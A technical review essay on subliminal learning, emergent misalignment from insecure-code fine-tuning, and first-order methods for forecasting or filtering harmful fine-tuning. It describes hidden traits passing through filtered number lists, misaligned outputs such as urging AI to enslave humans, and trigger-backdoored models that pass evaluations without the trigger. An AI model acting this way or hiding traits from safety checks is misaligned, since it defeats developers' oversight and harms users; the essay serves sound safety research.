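*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a linear account of a whole training run for language models in a restricted setting. The teacher is a language model with one fixed vector, called a steering vector, added to its activations in most layers. The vector is chosen to make the model say "cat", for example. The student's vector starts at zero, and only that vector is trained while the model's weights stay frozen. If we treat the vector as an extra set of weights, the theorem applies directly, with d equal to the teacher's vector.

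The student's first step pointed along Fd, where F is the version of JᵀJ for predicted probabilities, and its alignment with d was low. If F stays fixed, though, repeated steps correct the distortion. After k steps the student has recovered a fraction

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

of the teacher's vector along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ. For ηλ = 0.01, this is 99% after 460 steps, and for ηλ = 0.0001 it is under 5%. In an experiment with only 500 number lists, the student had recovered 99% along the steepest directions and 77% along the flattest after 10,000 steps. Its vector had a cosine of 0.969 with the prediction. The fixed-kernel claim therefore holds well for this run, but Chen and colleagues had kept the teacher's vector short to make it hold, and ordinary fine-tuning changes far more than one vector.

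That student trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token. Students normally train only on the tokens sampled from the teacher. The first gradients were almost identical either way, yet with sampled tokens the student stayed well short of the teacher's vector even after tens of thousands of lists. Sampling adds an error to the gradient, and undoing the distortion magnifies it. With N tokens, the final error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is about 1/√(λN). For a million tokens, that is 0.001 when λ = 1 and 0.1 when λ = 0.0001, which can exceed the teacher's component in that direction. Reducing this error takes new samples rather than more passes over the old ones.

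### From a direction to visible behavior

A prompted teacher has no weight change to copy, so something else has to take the place of d. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector. They averaged the difference that the prompt made to the teacher's activations and found that fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When they removed the teacher's direction while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Undoing the student's shift along its own learned direction removed more than half of the trait.

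Students trained on data from teachers with random vectors learned those vectors too, without acquiring any recognizable trait. Among preferences for 16 animals, those that transferred were mostly the ones the teacher's vector could produce when added directly to the original model. A student can therefore move towards its teacher, as the theorem describes, without behaving differently on any question an evaluator would think to ask.

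This account fits well with the first-order one, since it describes how activations change, while the theorem explains why training pushes the student towards the teacher. The sign guarantee does not carry over completely, because an ordinary student has no trainable steering vector. It has to imitate the vector's effect with other weights, so the gradients on the two sides of the calculation differ.

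The theorem also doesn't explain every case of hidden transfer. Madl trained teacher language models to favor one word, then left that word out of the loss when training the student. The student's probability for the word still rose from less than 0.0001 to about 0.5, because the teacher had also come to favor words with similar vectors in the output matrix. Removing the overlap between the word's vector and theirs nearly eliminated the transfer. Madl concludes that this route does not depend on shared starting weights, since different models learn similar relationships between words.

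### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

The theorem concerns plain gradient descent on all the weights. Most experiments on open models use LoRA and Adam, and researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning requires them.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (June 2026) argue that subliminal learning does need LoRA. They trained Qwen students on 10,000 lists at many LoRA ranks. The original model named the cat in 9.5% of its answers. After training, the rate was 11% at rank 2, 39% at rank 8 and 1% at rank 128. The rates for other animals peaked at other ranks, and the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning.

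The effect also depended heavily on context. The rank-8 student's 39% fell to 2.6% without the system prompt used in training, and to 1.0% with a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. Switching on the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect. A trait this sensitive to the prompt would be an unreliable way to influence a model, but a safety test could also easily miss it.

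Morgulis and Hewitt (April 2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found transfer outside these limits. Their teachers had a trained steering vector instead of a system prompt, and traits transferred more strongly in four models. Traits still transferred with both full fine-tuning under Adam and LoRA under plain SGD. Blank and colleagues had argued that SGD fails because a few LoRA weights with very large gradients dominate its updates. After an extensive search, Morgulis and Hewitt used much larger step sizes for SGD than for Adam. They did not test full fine-tuning with SGD, the setup closest to the theorem.

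Part of the disagreement comes from the different teachers, and a November 2026 paper by Feng and colleagues explains much of the rest. Nief and colleagues had used one step size for every rank, although low ranks need larger ones. Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak at middle ranks, but it disappeared when they tuned the step size for each rank. Transfer was then strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 lists, the student named the cat in 87% of its answers at rank 1 and in 3% after full fine-tuning. With 500,000 lists, transfer was strong at every rank and under full fine-tuning. Plain SGD also produced transfer at rank 8 with 100,000 different lists, but not with 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of steps.

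Subliminal learning also occurs with full fine-tuning, so it is not only a LoRA artifact, but full fine-tuning needs far more data. Feng and colleagues chose the step sizes that gave the strongest transfer, which an ordinary developer would have no reason to do. When they instead chose the step size that best predicted unseen number lists, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred at low LoRA ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank.

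### Does staying near the starting weights strengthen it?

A penalty for leaving the starting weights keeps the student where the first-order approximation is most accurate, but in a linear model it weakens the transfer. With a penalty (λ/2)‖Δw‖², the student recovers a fraction s/(s + λ) of the teacher's change along each eigenvector of JᵀJ with eigenvalue s, and this fraction falls as λ rises.

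Feng and colleagues nevertheless found that penalties on LoRA's two factor matrices greatly increased transfer. They also tested phantom transfer, in which a teacher with a hidden preference answers ordinary requests, and filters remove any answer that refers to the preference. The table shows single runs with a squared penalty. The last column gives the effective number of directions in the weight update, averaged over the weight matrices.

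| Data and preference | Student | Transfer without penalty (%) | Transfer with penalty (%) | Directions, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 number lists, cats | LoRA, rank 128 | 0 | 78 | 36.6, 1.4 |
| Phantom transfer, Catholicism | LoRA, rank 256 | 26 | 52 | 9.0, 1.1 |
| Phantom transfer, Catholicism | Full fine-tuning | 14 | 21 | 1,010, 1,025 |

The bottom row most directly tests the effect of staying near the starting weights, because its penalty acted on the distance from them. That penalty helped only slightly. In the LoRA runs, the penalty compressed the update to little more than one direction. This is expected, because for a given product BA, the smallest possible value of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) is the sum of the product's singular values, and penalizing that sum favors low rank.

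A preference for simple updates therefore explains these results better than closeness to the starting weights. Feng and colleagues suggest that a simple trait is an easy way to fit the teacher's data when the student can't memorize individual lists. More unique data would help by making memorization harder and by reducing the sampling error that Chen and colleagues describe. But transfer doesn't require a simple update, since full fine-tuning on a million lists transferred a love of owls through an update with about 1,900 directions.

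Keeping a student close to the original model's outputs may have a different effect from keeping it close to the original weights. In a third setting, students learned from pairs of better and worse answers selected to match a hidden preference, and a stronger penalty for departing from the original model's outputs increased transfer. But Liu and colleagues found that a similar penalty can suppress misalignment learned from number lists, though it reduced accuracy on the number task by about 12 points. Penalizing movement only along a measured trait direction worked better, lowering the misaligned rate from 29.5% to 6.4% with almost no loss of accuracy. This method works only for a trait that the developer already suspects.

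### What this means for filtering training data

The theorem implies that filtering the shared data by topic may not stop a student from moving towards its teacher. Removing inputs removes rows from J, but the proof still applies to the rows that remain. If the teacher's change affects any remaining output to first order, a student with the same starting weights takes its first step partly towards the teacher, even if none of the remaining inputs concern owls or violence.

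The theorem doesn't prove that a filter must fail if it discards some of the teacher's answers, because the theorem assumes that the student learns from the teacher's actual outputs. Suppose the starting model continues a list with a 7 half the time and the teacher does so 60% of the time. If a filter throws away half of the teacher's 7s, they make up only 43% of the remaining answers, and training on those answers moves the student away from the teacher.

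The evidence that such filters fail is experimental, as is all the evidence about misalignment and visible behavior. Content filtering sometimes helps. When Feng and colleagues rebuilt the Catholicism data with a stricter AI judge, which caught answers with words such as "reverence", students named Catholicism about half as often at rank 1. But number lists contain no such words for a judge to catch.

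Some training methods involve no teacher-written text to filter. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had students write their own answers to harmless requests, while a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability it gave to each token. The students still became misaligned, and more so than students fine-tuned on the teacher's answers. A developer who trains one model on another's outputs therefore needs to know how the teacher behaves and whether the two models share starting weights. Testing the data on one student is not enough, because the same number lists produced a 3% preference for cats under full fine-tuning and an 87% preference with a rank-1 LoRA.

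## Forecasting harmful effects of fine-tuning from its first gradient

Before fine-tuning a model on a new dataset, a developer would like to know whether the result will be safe. Reading the data may not show this, since even lists of numbers generated by one model can pass its traits to another model trained on them. But the first training step depends only on the data, the optimizer and the starting weights, so the developer can compute it in advance and check whether it makes harmful answers more likely. If the model's outputs stay roughly linear in its weights during fine-tuning, that step should be a good guide to the effect of the whole run.

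### Emergent misalignment

Such a forecast is hardest when the harm lies outside the subject of the training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues found an example in 2025 and studied it further in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested that a user who complained about their husband hire a hitman. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

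Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, such as for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, not just their content. A useful forecast must predict different effects for the two insecure-code datasets, even though the code is the same.

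*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) did produce misalignment, but the outcome depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

### Forecasting from one step

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested a first-step forecast on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The share of misaligned answers has no gradient, so Nadaf used a score that does. For each question q, let a⁺ be a misaligned answer and a⁻ an aligned answer of similar length. The margin is

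M(w) = log p(a⁺ | q) − log p(a⁻ | q),

where p is the probability that the model with weights w gives to the answer. If the margin rises, the misaligned answer has become more likely relative to the aligned one. Nadaf used 195 such pairs of answers, which belonged to 75 groups of prompts.

Adam's first step, like SignGD, moves every weight by the step size η, up or down. If L is the loss on the fine-tuning data and w₀ the starting weights, the predicted change in the margin is ηR, where

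R = −∇M(w₀)·sign(∇L(w₀)).

The choice of optimizer can reverse the forecast. Suppose a model has two weights, the margin's gradient is (3, −1), and the loss gradient is (−0.2, −5). Adam raises both weights by η, which raises the margin by 2η. Plain gradient descent raises them by 0.2η and 5η, which lowers the margin by 4.4η.

Nadaf computed R for each prompt group, then fine-tuned the model on insecure code and, separately, on the educational version, with three random seeds each. The correlation between R and the actual change in the margin was between 0.77 and 0.80 at every checkpoint through the end of the run at step 375. The first step therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the variation in this change between prompt groups.

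| Training step | 20 | 50 | 100 | 180 | 300 | 375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, insecure code | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Average rise in margin, insecure code | 37.4 | 39.0 | 38.7 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Average rise in margin, educational code | 34.5 | 34.4 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 35.0 |

This is a good result for a calculation that needs no training, but the 375-step horizon makes it only slightly more impressive, because the average margin had made about 95% of its total movement by step 20. A forecast that was right at that point would stay about right to the end. After seeing the results, Nadaf also fitted the line that relates R to the movement, so the test shows that R can rank the prompts but not that it can predict how far each margin will move.

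### What the first step fails to distinguish

R mostly predicts how easily a prompt's margin moves under any fine-tuning. Across the prompt groups, the readings for insecure and educational code correlated at 0.99, and the reading from one dataset predicted movement under the other nearly as well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly reports that a model's activations on the evaluation questions, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards.

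A small part of R reflects the intent behind the dataset. R was higher for insecure than for educational code in 69% of the prompt groups, and the average difference was about 7% of the level common to both. Nadaf could detect this difference only by comparing the two datasets on the same prompts. The next table gives the average cosine between several weight changes and the margin's gradient.

| Weight change | Cosine with the margin's gradient |
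|---|---|
| First step, insecure code with the answers shuffled among requests | 0.0317 |
| First step, benign chat | 0.0235 |
| First step, insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step, secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step, educational code | 0.0179 |
| Complete weight changes of three misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

The absolute level is useless as a warning, because a developer who rejected every dataset above some threshold would reject ordinary chat before insecure code. The difference between a dataset and a closely matched harmless one is informative, but a developer with a new dataset rarely has such a match.

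The complete weight changes of the misaligned models have cosines five to seven times lower than that of the first step on insecure code. Those models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, so the difference in subject may explain part of the gap. The margin can also rise even when the cosine is low. In the earlier three-weight network, the first step has a cosine of 1 with the output's initial gradient, while the complete weight change has a cosine of only 0.74. Yet the output rises ten times as much as that initial gradient predicts, so the starting gradient is a poor guide to where a long run ends.

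Nadaf's fine-tuned models also behaved differently from what the margin would suggest. A judge model rated 400 answers from each model and found 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after educational code, the reverse of the expected order. One likely reason for the low rates is that the margin averaged about −79 before fine-tuning, so even a rise of 39.5 left the aligned answer far more likely on average. The margin can therefore change a lot without changing what the model writes, so the correlation of almost 0.8 validates a forecast of the margin but does not validate a forecast of misaligned behavior.

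Another difficulty is that misalignment may not be apparent at the start of fine-tuning. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the probabilities of misaligned choices changed rapidly at first on both secure and insecure code, and the two kinds of run separated only after about 40 steps. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models mastered the task before they became misaligned, and stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases. Using a lower step size also removed 76.5% of the misalignment in that paper's experiments. Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping is a solution, because their model was still improving at the coding task after misalignment appeared. The first gradient does not depend on the step size or the length of the run, so it cannot be used to predict which step sizes and run lengths will produce a misaligned model.

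### Removing a direction from activations or from weight updates

If the first gradient contains a small harmful component, one might try to remove it during training. Nadaf compared two ways of doing this, using directions found in the original model.

To find them, Nadaf had the model read identical text twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave up to four directions at each of three layers. Let the columns of Q be these directions at one layer, with length 1 and perpendicular to each other. During fine-tuning on risky financial advice, Nadaf replaced the activations h at that layer with

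h − QQᵀh,

which removes everything along those directions. Nadaf switched this off before testing the model, so the test measured what the weights had learned.

With the projection, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing equally many random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior in its training data, as its rate of giving reckless financial advice fell from 90% to zero. Nadaf measured both behaviors with the same alignment scale, so anything that generally raises alignment scores would lower both rates. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the projection removed misalignment in particular or the capacity to play any bad character. The random directions are also an imperfect control, because the model's activations use them much less.

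For the other intervention, Nadaf left the activations alone and removed the same directions from the gradients of the matrices that write into them. This barely changed the rate of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% with the filter and 26.7% without it. The model learned the narrow behavior about as well as before. These runs trained fewer kinds of weight matrix than the activation experiment did, so each result is comparable only with its own control. Still, the choice of matrices alone can't easily explain the gap between 0.0% and 26.6%, because the two experiments' controls had similar rates.

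The weight filter can fail to block a harmful trait. Suppose the trait depends on activity along a direction u, and a later layer turns activity along another direction v into activity along u. Training can then increase activity along v, which the filter allows, and the later layer increases activity along u even though no weight update pointed along u. The activation method instead removes activity along u wherever the projection is applied, which also changes every gradient that would have passed back through u.

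A direction in activation space therefore need not mean the same thing in weight space. To first order, the relevant quantity is the gradient of the activation along u with respect to all the trained weights, which includes the route through v. In the finished models, the component along the directions taken from the activations made up only 0.3% of the weight change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. This undermines an explanation based on those directions, but Nadaf did not test a filter built from the full gradient, so a better first-order explanation might still work.

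### Scoring individual training examples

Ranking the examples within a dataset is easier than forecasting the outcome of a run. All the scores refer to the same model and the same harmful behavior, so a prompt whose response changes easily raises them all and has less effect on their order. Several methods use first-order scores to rank examples and remove risky ones before fine-tuning.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, start with one harmful request and a simple measure of safety S, the model's score for "I" as the first word of its answer minus its score for "Sure". Refusals often begin with "I cannot", while compliant answers often begin with "Sure". The risk score of a training example x is

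g(∇Lₓ(w₀))·∇S(w₀),

where Lₓ is the loss on x and g stands for the optimizer's adjustment of the gradient. A positive score means that a small step on x would lower S.

They prove that leaving out an example changes the final safety score by η times the example's average risk score along the run, plus an error of order nη², where n is the number of steps. Relative to the main term, the error grows with nη, so the guarantee weakens as the run gets longer. In practice, the risk score is computed only at the starting weights instead of being averaged along the run. The theorem does not cover that substitution, so only experiments can justify it.

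Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse, was 98% without the filter and 1% with it. In a second test, where the examples gave the model a new identity but contained nothing openly harmful, the filter lowered the rate from 75% to 1%. Llama Guard, which judges the text itself, lowered it only to 53%. One harmful request was enough to compute the filter's scores, which had a correlation of 0.92 with the average scores from nine other requests.

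The filter worked less well when more of the data was harmful.

| Harmful share of the data | Attack success, no filter (%) | After one round of filtering (%) | After two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 1 | – |
| 50% | 98 | 26 | 1 |
| 90% | 97 | 95 | 25 |

The method also stopped working when Hu and colleagues computed the scores with a model already trained on harmful data. The score depends on the gradient at w₀, and that model's gradients no longer separate harmful from benign examples.

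In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use task vectors instead of a safety score. They fine-tune one copy of the model on harmful answers and another for safety, which gives a danger direction and a safety direction in the weights. They then scale each example's one-step update to the same length in each weight matrix and calculate the example's risk as the update's component along the danger direction minus its component along the safety direction.

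To test the scores, they ranked ordinary instruction data by risk and fine-tuned a separate model on each of five subsets of 1,000 examples, from the highest risk to the lowest. For Qwen3-8B on the Dolly dataset, attack success fell from 71% on the riskiest subset to 29%, 10%, 7% and 3% on the others. It fell from each subset to the next in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. A random ranking would produce this order once in 120 tries on average. Scores from Qwen3-8B also ranked the subsets correctly for a model four times as large. These tests are stronger evidence than Nadaf's correlation because they compare the scores with how the fine-tuned models behaved.

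The same researchers found that safety does not fall in proportion to how far the weights move. While Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, the weights first moved 6 units along the danger direction and a separate safety rating fell only from 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the rating collapsed to below 1. At the first phase's rate, a further fall of 3 points would have taken another 18 units. A linear score can rank examples by how hard they push the weights along the danger direction, but it doesn't measure how close the model is to such a collapse.

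For this reason, Wang and colleagues compute their scores at weights where safety is sensitive to changes in the weights, including a checkpoint from partway through a fine-tuning run. When the scores were computed at less sensitive weights, attack success for the subset scored as riskiest was 38% instead of 71%, and the scores no longer ranked the five subsets correctly. The first gradient was therefore not necessarily the best one for the forecast.

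*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) computes gradients after training, using two models already misaligned by training on insecure code. It compares the gradients of training examples with those of the models' harmful answers. In this comparison, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 60% of the time for a Qwen model and 87% of the time for a Mistral model. This links the narrow data to the broad behavior more directly than anything in Nadaf's study, but it explains the behavior after training rather than forecasting it.

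They then used a similar score to filter Tulu 3, a public set of 939,343 examples for training assistants, removing the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest largely kept their other abilities, and an attack that searches for text to make a model comply had success rates up to 22% lower against them. The removed examples included failed tool calls and arithmetic word problems, which few people would have flagged as dangerous.

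### Recomputing the gradient during training

If the starting gradient becomes outdated, a developer can recompute it. *ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this to correct fine-tuning as it happens. It defines S as the average safety of the model's answers to harmful requests, as rated by another model, and uses the gradient of S to predict, to first order, how a weight change will affect S.

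ASCENT uses the largest components of this gradient to shrink the parts of each fine-tuning update that would lower S. At regular intervals, it also uses them to add a small update that raises S as much as possible for its size and rank.

Qi and colleagues recompute the safety gradient every 16 steps. They chose this interval by measuring the cosine between the gradient's main components at one checkpoint and those some steps later. The cosine fell gradually, but after 16 steps it was still above 0.8 for all four models on all four tasks. At a cosine of 0.8, a small move along the old gradient achieves 80% of the gain from a move of the same size along the new one.

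Average attack success ranged from 5.4% to 11.1% across tasks with an interval of 16 steps, and from 9.0% to 15.8% with an interval of 24. Outdated gradients may not explain all of that difference, since a longer interval also means fewer safety updates. The right interval will also depend on the run. These runs lasted only 80 steps, at a fortieth of the step size Hu and colleagues used in their main experiments, so the gradient could become outdated much sooner in an ordinary run.

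Qi and colleagues also checked the predictions by applying weight changes of different sizes to two models at various checkpoints, then measuring safety on 100 new requests. Sizes are relative to the update that ASCENT normally makes. The second column uses an independent judge, and the last two use ratings from the model that also supplied the gradient.

| Size of weight change | Correlation, independent judge | Correlation, same judge | Correct direction, same judge (%) |
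|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.90 | 0.96 | 97.4 |
| One half | 0.88 | 0.95 | 96.2 |
| Normal | 0.84 | 0.92 | 94.3 |
| Double | 0.68 | 0.77 | 85.7 |

The agreement falls because the error of a first-order prediction grows with the square of the weight change, while the predicted change grows only in proportion to it. An error of 15% of the predicted change at the normal weight change would become 30% if the weight change doubled. Recomputing the gradient means each prediction covers a smaller weight change, which keeps the error manageable.

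These correlations are slightly inflated because the test included every direction together with its reverse, so a method that got only the signs right would already show a substantial correlation. This is still the best numerical validation of a first-order safety prediction in these studies. It covers a single small update at a known checkpoint, so it supports local linearity but doesn't show that the gradient at step 0 predicts the model at step 80.

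ASCENT brought attack success below that of the original model in all 16 combinations of model and task, by up to 35.5 percentage points. It did this by repeatedly measuring safety and correcting the model rather than by predicting the outcome in advance.

### When a forecast is good enough

A first-order score is useful for deciding which examples to inspect or leave out. The starting model should be safe, and the scores should come from the optimizer and weights that the run will use. It also helps if most of the data is harmless and if mistakes do little harm, as when a wrongly removed example is one of a million.

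Reddy and colleagues' results suggest how much a screen would miss. Suppose insecure code makes up a small part of a dataset of otherwise secure code, and the scores of both kinds follow bell curves of equal width. Discarding the top 20% of examples by score would then remove about 76% of the insecure ones using the Mistral model's scores, but only 32% using the Qwen model's. The insecure examples that remain could still do harm. In earlier work they cite, fine-tuning on 100 benign-looking examples, chosen by their gradients, raised attack success above 70%.

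A low score is not evidence that fine-tuning will be safe, because it covers only the behavior someone chose to measure. GradShield measures how the model begins its answer to a harmful request. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code typically still refuse such requests, although they give misaligned answers to innocent questions. A score based on refusal is therefore unlikely to flag the data that causes emergent misalignment.

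Assurance that a fine-tuned model is safe has to come from testing it. Hu and colleagues' method fine-tunes on all the data first, filters the data only if the model fails a safety evaluation, and evaluates again after retraining. They assume that the evaluation is accurate and exclude attacks designed to get past it. Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the user's message. These models would pass an evaluation that didn't include the trigger.
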